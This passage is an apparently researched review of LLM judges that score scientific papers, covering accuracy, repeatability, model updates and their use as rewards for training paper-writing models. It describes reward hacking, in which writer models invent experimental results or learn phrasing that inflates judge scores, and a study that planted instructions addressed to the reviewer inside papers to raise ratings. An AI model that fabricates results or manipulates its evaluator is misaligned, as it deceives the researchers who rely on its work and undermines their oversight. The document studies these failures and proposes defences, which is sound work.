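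The effect size has to be calculated from the test statistics, which are consistent with 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, half the stated numbers. Assuming those smaller numbers, GPT-5.4 scored an accepted paper above a rejected one 79% of the time, Claude 75% and Gemini 69%, counting ties as half. Human ratings did so 92% of the time, but they had helped produce the decisions. The sample also contained far more papers selected for oral presentation than a normal batch, which makes accepted papers easier to recognise.

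That study included no trained judge. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) provide the most useful comparison because they ran DeepReviewer and recent closed-source models on the same ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026. Half of the papers had been accepted, so giving every paper the same verdict would score 50%. Konan et al. also adjusted each existing judge's accept threshold on a small separate sample when that improved accuracy, which removes much of the calibration problem.

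PaperScorer is a judge built by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 ICLR submissions. It outputs "Accept" or "Reject" without writing a critique, and its score is the probability of "Accept". One version reads text and the other reads images of the pages.

| Judge | Decision accuracy | Accepted paper outscores rejected one | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer, page images | 68.3% | 73.6% | 0.48 |
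| PaperScorer, text | 66.0% | 72.1% | 0.47 |
| DeepReviewer (14B), text | 64.9% | 66.7% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5, text | 64.4% | 68.1% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 62.8% | 67.3% | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an agent | 61.2% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| DeepReviewer (7B), text | 59.7% | 61.8% | 0.22 |

The larger DeepReviewer and GPT-5.5 are within 1.5 points of each other on accuracy and on separating accepted from rejected papers. That is a good result for a 14-billion-parameter model that a laboratory can run itself, but DeepReviewer may have trained on some of the test papers, which could have raised its scores. Konan and colleagues describe its training data as ending with ICLR 2024, but Zhu and colleagues' training set contains 9,247 papers from ICLR 2025.

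GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage of its own, since its training data extend past the release of the ICLR 2025 decisions. Konan and colleagues found that it recognised many of the papers but recalled their decisions no better than chance, after allowing for its tendency to accept. It was also no more accurate on the papers it recognised than on the rest.

The Claude agent is another example of the difference between ranking and calibration. It could freely open the text and page images, and it ranked papers better than any other existing judge in the table. But it accepted only 27% of the papers in a set where half had been accepted, which lowered its accuracy.

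None of the judges beats trivial methods by much. A logistic regression on features such as length and the number of figure references reached 61.1% on ICLR papers, about the same as the Claude agent and only 4 points below DeepReviewer. Konan and colleagues roughly estimate from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment that noise in the decisions limits any judge to about 80% on a balanced set.

Comparing PaperScorer with DeepReviewer comes close to the test proposed earlier. PaperScorer gives only a score, while DeepReviewer also writes reviews. PaperScorer did better, even at matching reviewers' ratings, which it never saw in training. The two differ in base model and training data, so writing reviews may not be why DeepReviewer did worse. Konan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a version that reasoned before its verdict, rewarding it mainly for the right decision. It reached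 only 56% accuracy from text and ranked papers barely better than chance. They think a single noisy accept/reject label is too weak a signal for learning to reason about a whole paper.

The most recent results are from Guo, who ran twenty closed-source models in November 2026 on ICLR 2027 submissions that were still under review, so no model could have seen the decisions. The new review form has only four ratings, and the models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2.

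Guo therefore also asked each model for the paper's percentile rank among all submissions. On a separate set of papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated acceptances from rejections no better than chance, while its percentiles put the accepted paper above the rejected one 66% of the time. Asking for a percentile is an easy way to improve a prompted judge's ranking of papers.

Guo compared the models with a human reviewer by testing how well each one's scores correlated with the mean rating of two other reviewers. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles had a correlation of 0.44 with that mean, compared with 0.23 for the human reviewer's ratings. On 119 papers, the correlations were 0.31 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.14 for the human reviewer. The uncertainty intervals for all three differences between model and reviewer just include zero. Current closed-source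 models probably rank papers at least as well as one human reviewer does, but no one has yet tested a trained review-writing judge against them on these submissions.

### Who writes the better criticisms?

Agreement on scores doesn't show whether the critiques are good. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which worked as agents with access to the manuscript, supplementary files and code. The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

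GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining all three, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models' scores were not statistically distinguishable from that reviewer's. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

The format helped the models somewhat. They could list at most five criticisms and had to quote evidence, while human reviewers didn't have to quote anything and averaged almost nine points per review. A person who adds a few minor remarks at the end of a review lowers their percentage. Even so, this is much stronger evidence of useful critiques than a matching score would be, because experts in the right subfield checked each point.

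In the study, two different AI reviewers raised the same issue more often than two humans did (21% against 3%), so using a second commercial model for some of the simulated reviewers may add less variety to a panel than one would hope. Kim and colleagues also found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews, including losing track of material spread over several long files and treating minor issues as serious.

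No comparable expert study covers the judges trained on conference reviews. Li and colleagues' benchmark suggests that these judges lag behind closed-source models, since OpenReviewer's recall of weaknesses was less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhu and colleagues report the opposite for DeepReviewer, whose reviews beat o1's in 88% of comparisons and DeepSeek-R1's in 80%.

But the referee in those comparisons was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which had also written part of DeepReviewer's training data, so it may have been biased towards a familiar style. On technical accuracy alone, it rated most comparisons as ties, with DeepReviewer ahead of o1 in 25% and behind in 12%. The scientists' ratings in Kim and colleagues' study deserve more weight, so closed-source models are the safer choice for a developer who mainly wants criticisms to show to authors.

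### Does the judge repeat itself?

Weng and colleagues measured how closely scores matched human ratings, and concluded that CycleReviewer has "superior scoring consistency" compared with closed-source models. But they report no test in which CycleReviewer reviews the same paper twice, and Zhu and colleagues report none for DeepReviewer.

A trained judge may well vary between runs because it has learned to reproduce reviewers' disagreement. PaperScorer avoids this problem by taking its score directly from the model's probabilities, without sampling a critique.

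Several groups have measured how repeatable prompted judges' scores are on papers. In *Style over Substance?*, each model reviewed ten ICLR 2026 papers ten times. The standard deviation of the scores for one paper was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the open-weight models Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, 0.85 for GLM-4.7, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At 1.24, two runs would differ by 1.4 points on average, almost as much as two human reviewers of the same paper. Repeatability evidently depends more on the model than on whether its weights are public.

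Guo found a similar range. When each model was run again on up to 24 papers, one paper crossed the accept threshold for each of two Claude Opus versions, three crossed it for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and five crossed it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Percentiles from two runs of the same Opus version had rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.94.

A judge's scores can vary little between runs and still produce an unstable ranking. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini score 11,513 abstracts three times. The standard deviation of a paper's three scores averaged only 0.23, but the rank correlation between runs was 0.36, because the scores were so tightly bunched that small changes reordered the papers. On their smaller set, averaging two runs raised the correlation with the human standard from 0.40 to 0.46, and adding a third run did not raise it further.

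High repeatability says just as little about human agreement. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open-weight judges score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the results with the average of nine people:

| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with people | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points |
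| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points |

The judge that was more consistent with itself agreed less with people. Disagreement among the nine human raters can't explain this, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. The answers being judged came from a very weak model and averaged 130 characters, so the numbers don't carry over to papers, but a judge can clearly be more consistent without agreeing more with people.

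*APRES* (2026), which presents a system for revising papers, ran one model twice as a review committee and found that the two runs agreed with each other more than the two NeurIPS committees did. Both runs share the model's biases, so their greater agreement is not evidence of better decisions.

### When two ways of judging disagree

A judge's scores can also contradict its comparisons. It may give draft A a higher score than draft B and then prefer B when it sees them side by side. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this on about 10,800 pairs of chatbot answers, scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scores and comparisons conflicted on 28.0% of pairs, and those of the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B on 23.3%. Some of these conflicts are mild, because they include pairs where the scores tied but the judge preferred one answer in the comparison.

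Comparisons also contradicted one another. A judge might prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. GPT-4o produced at least one contradiction of this kind, or a similar one involving ties, in 24.3% of groups of five answers, and Llama 70B did so in 15.2%.

Having the judge use a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, reduced the conflicts to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama. The same method also breaks tied scores. For comparisons, showing the judge each pair in both orders and adding up the probabilities of each outcome cut the contradictions in groups of five to 6.0% for GPT-4o and 4.4% for Llama. Both methods need the model's token probabilities, which a developer always has with an open-weight judge.

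A judge can be trained to make its scores and comparisons agree. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on judgements with explicit criteria, then trained it to ignore answer order and length. In a last stage of reinforcement learning, they rewarded it when its scores and comparisons agreed. On their own benchmark, the trained model's scores and comparisons agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the base model before this training and 52.9% for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model.

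Yang and colleagues tested no closed-source judge. They also don't report how often the trained judge's two methods agreed without the last stage, so the reward may explain only part of the agreement. Even with that stage, the two methods disagreed about a third of the time. A developer who trains a writing model on scores from one kind of judging and tests it with another can expect some of the apparent progress to disappear.

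### When the provider changes the model

Closed-source judges also vary because providers replace them every few months. Guo gave old and new versions the same randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 papers, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, accepted 10%. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of 60 papers, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. The differences between versions are far larger than those between repeat runs of one version.

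Stating the acceptance rate in the prompt didn't help. When Guo told both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the older one accepted 92% of a smaller sample and the newer one 12%.

To find the cause, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' critiques and had each version rate each critique alongside the paper. Replacing the older version's critique with the newer one's lowered the share of acceptances by 36 percentage points. This is close to the direct test proposed in the first section. At least for these models, the written critique affects the score.

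The newer critiques were harsher mainly in content rather than tone. In a version of the test without the paper, most of the effect remained after Guo had every critique rewritten in neutral language. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against the papers and found that similar shares were supported, 83% and 87% respectively. A more thorough reviewer finds more faults, which lowers the score unless something recalibrates it.

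The rankings changed much less between the two Opus versions than the verdicts did. Percentiles from the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers. When Guo had each version accept its own top 30%, they agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when they used their raw ratings. Anyone who relies on a closed-source judge should therefore record the exact version and use human-rated papers to reset the threshold after every update.

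A developer can keep using the same weights for an open-weight judge like CycleReviewer for as long as a project lasts. But conferences change over time, and Konan and colleagues found that a judge trained on papers up to 2025 did poorly on those from 2026. They expect any such judge to need regular retraining. Fixed weights are still a substantial advantage over closed-source models within a single training run, where every draft must be judged by the same standard.

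## Using the judge's scores to train or select writers

Weng and colleagues used CycleReviewer's scores to train their paper-writing model, CycleResearcher. The training raised those scores, but there is much less evidence that it improved the papers.

### CycleResearcher's training loop

The writer first learned by supervised fine-tuning on 12,696 published papers. Its input was a paper's reference list with the abstracts of the cited works, and its target was the paper itself. For the next stage, Weng and colleagues collected the reference lists of 4,152 recent papers to use as prompts. Each round of training then has five steps:

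1. Draw a third of the prompts.
2. Have the writer produce three papers for each prompt.
3. Score each paper with CycleReviewer, using the mean of its simulated reviewers' ratings.
4. Pair the highest-scoring paper, $y_w$, with the lowest-scoring one, $y_l$, and ignore the third.
5. Train the writer for one pass over the pairs, and begin the next round with the updated writer.

Pairing the drafts the judge scores highest and lowest out of three reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order. If half of the variance in scores between drafts comes from real differences in quality and half from the judge's error, and both are normally distributed, the judge would put two random drafts in the right order 75% of the time, and the best and worst of three in the right order about 84% of the time.

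For a pair of papers written from prompt $x$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x).$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the writer produces paper $y$, and $|y|$ is the paper's length in tokens. The first term is the loss from simple preference optimisation (SimPO). It falls as the writer's average log-probability per token rises for the better paper relative to the worse one, and $\gamma$ sets the target margin between them. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ control the strength of the two terms.

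This formula uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that rates every paper too high does no harm here. But the formula also ignores how far apart the scores are, so a quarter-point difference, which may be pure noise, counts as much as a three-point difference.

The second term rewards the writer for making the better paper more likely in absolute terms, which SimPO alone doesn't do. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1.0 for the better paper and −1.1 for the worse one, and training moves them to −2.0 and −3.0. The gap grows from 0.1 to 1.0, so the SimPO loss falls. But the probability of a typical token in the better paper drops from 37% to 14%, and the lost probability goes to text that no judge has scored. SimPO also has no KL penalty to keep the writer near its starting point.

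Weng and colleagues removed parts of the method from their 12-billion-parameter writer to see what each contributed:

| Version | Mean score from CycleReviewer | Share of papers it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.36 | 35.1% |
| Without repeated rounds | 5.21 | 32.9% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 5.12 | 29.8% |
| Without the likelihood term | 4.91 | 12.0% |

Without the likelihood term, reinforcement learning made the writer worse, and the papers it wrote contained repetitive text and serious errors. The full method scored 0.24 points higher than fine-tuning alone, about half the gap between the average scores CycleReviewer gives to preprints (5.24) and accepted conference papers (5.69).

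Larger writers did no better, with the 72-billion-parameter version scoring 5.38 and the 123-billion one 5.15. Memory limits may be part of the reason, because they capped preference training at 10,000 tokens of each paper for the two larger writers and 18,000 for the smallest. The fine-tuning targets average 28,000 tokens, so the larger writers learned from scores for whole papers while training on only about the first third of the text.

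All of these scores come from CycleReviewer, the same judge that supplied the reward. No outside judge or human reader compared papers from before and after reinforcement learning, so the ablation shows only that the writer learned to produce papers that CycleReviewer scores higher.

### The best of 100 drafts

Weng and colleagues also used the judge for best-of-N selection. With 100 drafts to choose from, the mean score of the selected paper rose to 7.02, above the 5.69 for accepted papers. Even the harshest simulated reviewer gave the selected papers an average of 6.01.

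Three experts in language processing then rated papers that CycleReviewer had selected in this way. Each read ten of them, along with ten by AI Scientist, and followed the ICLR 2024 guidelines:

| Papers | CycleReviewer's mean score | Human mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at conferences | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |

CycleReviewer scored the papers it had selected 1.3 points above accepted papers, but they were 1.6 points below in the human scores. The human score for accepted papers comes from the real ICLR 2024 reviews, while CycleReviewer's score for them covers papers from several conferences. CycleReviewer also scored AI Scientist's papers higher than the experts did, but by only 0.7 points, compared with 2.2 points for the papers it had selected.

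Selection produces a gap like this even when the judge is fairly good. The top-scoring paper out of 100 is usually a good one that the judge has also overrated. If half of the variation in scores is error, as in the example above, half of the 1.66-point rise from selection is error too, and the true improvement is about 0.8 points. Scoring the winners again would remove some of that error, but not the judge's lasting biases.

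The human study is too small to show how much selection helped. It included no unselected CycleResearcher papers, so the experts might have given those 4.8 as well, or 4.0. It also included no human-written papers, so we can't tell how strict the three experts were compared with ICLR's reviewers. If individual reviewers' strictness typically varies by half a point, a panel of three would be off by about 0.3 points, however many papers it read. Each expert received papers close to their own interests, so they may not all have read the same ten. The 2.2-point gap is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the 0.7-point gap between these papers and the average ICLR submission (5.5) is much less certain.

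Selection brings gains in some settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges pick the best of up to 40 answers to medical and scientific questions, and a larger model that took no part in the selection graded the winners. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points out of 100 with four candidates and 17.2 with 40. But the judge and the grader used the same list of criteria for each question, and the answers were at most 2,048 tokens long. A paper has no such list, and its faults are harder to find.

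### Results without experiments

To speed up training, Weng and colleagues had CycleResearcher make up its results instead of running experiments, as they openly state. CycleReviewer still gave its papers an average soundness score of 2.71 out of 4, almost the same as preprints (2.70) and close to accepted papers (2.83). AI Scientist, which does run experiments, got 2.48. AI Scientist's papers were weaker in other ways, averaging 8 references against CycleResearcher's 38, so CycleReviewer wasn't necessarily rewarding made-up results, but it evidently didn't penalise them.

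A judge that reads only the text can't tell real results from invented ones unless the text gives the invention away, for example because two tables disagree or a result is implausibly good. Its score $s$ comes from $p(s\mid d)$, which depends only on the document $d$. If two teams submit identical papers, but one ran the experiments and the other invented the numbers, the judge has the same chance of giving each paper any particular score. More training on reviews might help the judge spot inconsistencies and implausible results, but it can't provide evidence that the experiments were run.

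People who read only the text have the same problem. The three experts gave CycleResearcher's selected papers 2.6 for soundness and AI Scientist's 2.2, even though Weng and colleagues had told them to look critically at the experimental design.

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because a writer that invents its results instead of running experiments can choose the ones that score highest. If the judge gives a higher score to a method that beats its baseline by 5% than to one that beats it by 1%, the easiest way to raise the score is to write 5%, and nothing in the loss discourages this.

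Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the writer might exploit the judge, and they suggest updating the two models together. That could help with stock phrases or patterns of writing that the judge overrates. Catching invented results requires something outside the judge to compare the paper with a record of the experiments. Weng and colleagues took a step toward this with one example paper, for which AI Scientist ran experiments that CycleResearcher had designed.

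### Separating drafts of the same paper

Tests of a judge usually compare papers on different topics by different authors, while training compares drafts written from the same prompt, which tend to be much more alike. A judge may rank a conference's submissions well and still give eight such drafts the same score, and then the writer learns nothing from them.

Zhang and colleagues studied how much these ties matter. They trained small writers with GRPO to answer open-ended questions, sampling eight answers per question. A judge checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. In one version the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 10.

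They measured both the share of answer pairs within a group that are tied and the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal. Suppose six of the eight answers in a group earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0. Then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 54%, but the writer can still learn from the group because its rewards aren't all equal.

Ratings produced fewer tied pairs than true/false verdicts in all eight combinations of writer, judge and subject, and fewer uniform groups in seven. Training on ratings produced a better writer than training on verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. Ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons with a 20-billion-parameter judge, but in only three of eight with a 3-billion-parameter judge. Most of the differences were small, for example 0.285 against 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 1.

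Zhang and colleagues found that the larger judge's ratings trained better writers than its true/false verdicts did, even though the ratings were less accurate by the team's measure. They conclude that better judgements aren't always more useful for training. The accuracy comparison is a little shaky, because they checked the verdicts against a majority vote of three stronger models but the ratings against those models' average rating. Still, it makes sense that a slightly less accurate score could be more useful if it separates answers that would otherwise tie.

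More ties don't always lead to a worse writer, however. In one medical setting, asking the judge for a verdict without a critique raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69% and the share of uniform groups from 6% to 39%. The resulting writer scored 0.323, compared with 0.321 for the one trained with critiques.

Counting ties, judges that wrote the verdict before the critique trained the best writer in 12 of 16 comparisons, while critique-first and verdict-only judges each did so in three. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so the verdict-first judges' advantage over the verdict-only judges must come from the changed instructions or from chance. Small differences elsewhere in the study deserve the same caution.

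Hu and colleagues used CE-RM, their judge that writes shared criteria before scoring, to train a stronger writer, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A strong language model then graded its creative writing. The writer's score rose from 14.4 before training to 42.9 afterwards, or to 48.0 when each reward was the average of four of the judge's evaluations. Averaging both breaks ties and reduces noise, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

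Hu and colleagues settled on half-point steps from 0 to 10, because scores in steps of 0.1 often didn't match the evidence in the critique. For a judge of papers, it is therefore better to separate drafts by averaging the scores from several reviews, or by averaging the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, than by asking for finer scores.

### A checklist as the reward

Another way to get finer scores is to break the judgement into many small ones. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this for long-form writing such as stories and reports, with an average requested length of about 2,300 words. A large Qwen model turned each of 32,000 user requests into a checklist of about five or six questions. Some questions came straight from the request, and others covered things the user would expect without asking. An 8-billion-parameter model then marked whether the writing met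 each item fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and the average is the checklist reward.

The total reward is the average of that figure and a length reward. If $\delta$ is the difference between the actual and requested lengths, divided by the requested length, the length reward is 1 for $\delta\le 0.2$ and $\exp(-0.5(\delta-0.2))$ beyond that. If the user asks for 3,000 words and the story has 6,000, the length reward is 0.67, which lowers the total reward by about 0.16. Failing one item out of five lowers the total by 0.10.

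Chen and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning in which the same 8-billion-parameter model judged the overall quality of each response. The scores are from WritingBench, a test with 1,000 writing tasks and a trained critic model as the grader:

| Writer | Before training | Overall-quality reward | Checklist and length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 44.6 | 61.3 | 75.7 |
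| Qwen2.5, 7B | 57.0 | 70.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B, with reasoning | 72.4 | 79.7 | 82.6 |

The checklist gave better results each time, although its lead was much smaller for the strongest writer. It also worked with a weaker judge. The smallest writer scored 71.3 when a 4-billion-parameter model checked the list, 10 points more than when the larger model judged overall quality. In a small comparison, human readers also preferred the checklist-trained version of the Qwen3 writer.

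Some of the lead may come from the length reward, since these comparisons don't separate its effect from that of the checklist. WritingBench also grades each response against a list of criteria written for the task, so it suits a writer trained on checklists.

Chen and colleagues point out that checklist rewards varied more within a group of responses than overall-quality scores did. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a wider spread helps only if real differences between the responses have grown relative to the noise. The improvement on a separate benchmark suggests that they have.

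A checklist for papers could include questions such as whether the abstract matches the main table or whether the baselines are recent. These are easier to answer than "how good is this paper?", and a developer can test the judge on each one separately. But a writer can satisfy "includes an ablation study" by inventing one, so the checklist needs the same outside evidence as any other reward.

### Agreement on papers but not on rewrites

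Researchers usually justify using a judge as a reward model by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings across papers. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, tested whether this agreement also holds for changes within a paper.

They compared three scorers, none of which writes a critique. Two were 3-billion-parameter versions of PaperScorer, one trained on ICLR papers and the other on papers from a wider range of venues. The third was a logistic regression on word frequencies and simple features such as length and the number of figures. The regression scored an accepted ICLR paper higher than a rejected one 70.0% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the ICLR version of PaperScorer. These two scorers ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73.

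A language model then rewrote single paragraphs to make them more convincing without changing any facts or claims, and other models screened the results, leaving 3,321 rewrites of 198 papers. For each paper, Yang and Wang ranked the rewrites by how much each one raised each scorer's score, then compared the scorers' rankings. The correlation between the word counter and the ICLR model was −0.008 (confidence interval −0.047 to 0.031). The two PaperScorer models, which share a base model, had a correlation of 0.60 on the original papers but only 0.047 on the rewrites.

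When one PaperScorer model picked the best of five rewrites, the other model's score rose no more than it would have with a random pick.

These rewrites had little effect on any score, which makes agreement hard to detect. The average change was between 1.0 and 1.4 points out of 100, and adding a single space changed the scores about half as much. Yang and Wang's planned analysis used low-precision arithmetic, in which rounding errors hid the real changes, so these figures come from a second run at full precision. The rewrites also did not change the scientific content, so there was no correct ranking for the scorers to agree on. They might agree much more on a repaired proof or a missing baseline.

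Yang and Wang tried to test this by deleting a result that supported one of the paper's main claims. Neither PaperScorer model's score changed detectably more than when they deleted background text of similar length. But in a check of 20 such deletions, six had left the text incoherent or removed too much, and the remaining uncertainty was large enough to hide a real effect.

Review-writing judges may have the same weakness. An attempt to include DeepReviewer was inconclusive because it also failed a control test. But Yang and Wang cite an experiment with whole-paper revisions in which two generative reviewers' scores for the original papers had a correlation of 0.80, while their estimates of how much each revision improved the paper had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.42.

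Three CycleResearcher drafts from the same prompt differ by far more than a paragraph, so the near-zero correlations don't apply directly. But a writer in training learns from differences between drafts, and a judge's correlation with human ratings across a conference is weak evidence that the judge gets those differences right. A better test would use pairs of versions of the same paper where people know what improved.

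### Text aimed at the judge

A writer can also raise its score with text that addresses the judge directly. Zhu and colleagues added instructions for the reviewer to papers and compared the ratings before and after. DeepReviewer's average rating rose by 0.31 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's by 4.26. The increases for the other prompted models were between these two, and DeepSeek-R1's was only 0.60.

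Zhu and colleagues attribute DeepReviewer's resistance to manipulated papers to its step-by-step reviewing process, but they didn't test that explanation. Fine-tuning on thousands of reviews may instead have made the model less likely to follow instructions in a paper. Zhu and colleagues note that DeepReviewer isn't fully immune and suggest adding manipulated papers to its training data.

Reinforcement learning can teach the writer to manipulate the judge even if no one intends it. If the writer happens to produce a sentence that raises the judge's score, training will make such sentences more common. Even a 0.31-point rise would exceed the 0.24 points that CycleResearcher gained from its whole reinforcement-learning stage, although a different judge measured that gain.

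### Checks during training

The most important check is to have drafts scored by judges and people who play no part in the reward. A developer should regularly score a sample of drafts with a separate judge, preferably one built on a different base model. People should also rate a few dozen drafts from before, during and after training. Their batch should include human-written papers, not marked as such, because otherwise a low average could mean either weak drafts or strict raters. If the reward keeps rising while the outside ratings stay flat, the developer should stop training and go back to an earlier version of the writer. After best-of-N selection, the developer should report a score from a fresh run of the judge, never the score used to select the draft.

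A developer can estimate how much of the reward is noise by having the judge score some drafts twice. Suppose two scores for the same draft typically differ by 0.6 points, and scores for two drafts from the same prompt typically differ by 0.7. Then about 73% of the variation in scores between drafts ($0.6^2/0.7^2$) is noise, so the writer is learning mostly from noise. Averaging scores from more reviews per draft would help, as would leaving out pairs with nearly equal scores. The shares of tied pairs and of groups whose drafts all get the same score are also worth logging, since both may grow as the writer's drafts become more alike. If the score comes from token probabilities, the developer should compute it at full precision.

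A judge that catches a planted contradiction in a human-written paper may miss the same fault in a draft in the style the writer has developed during training, so the developer should repeat the test on new drafts every few hundred steps. The developer should also check that harmless changes to these drafts, such as an extra space or a light paraphrase, barely change the score.

Tracking features that are easy to fake, such as length, the number of references and the claimed improvement over the baseline, also helps. If the average claimed improvement climbs from 2% to 6% while the experiments stay the same, the writer is inventing better numbers. When there are real experiments, a program can compare each reported result with the logs and give no reward to a draft that doesn't match. A filter can also remove text addressed to the reviewer before the judge reads the draft. The filter should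 log its removals, because a rising count means the writer has learned to produce such text.
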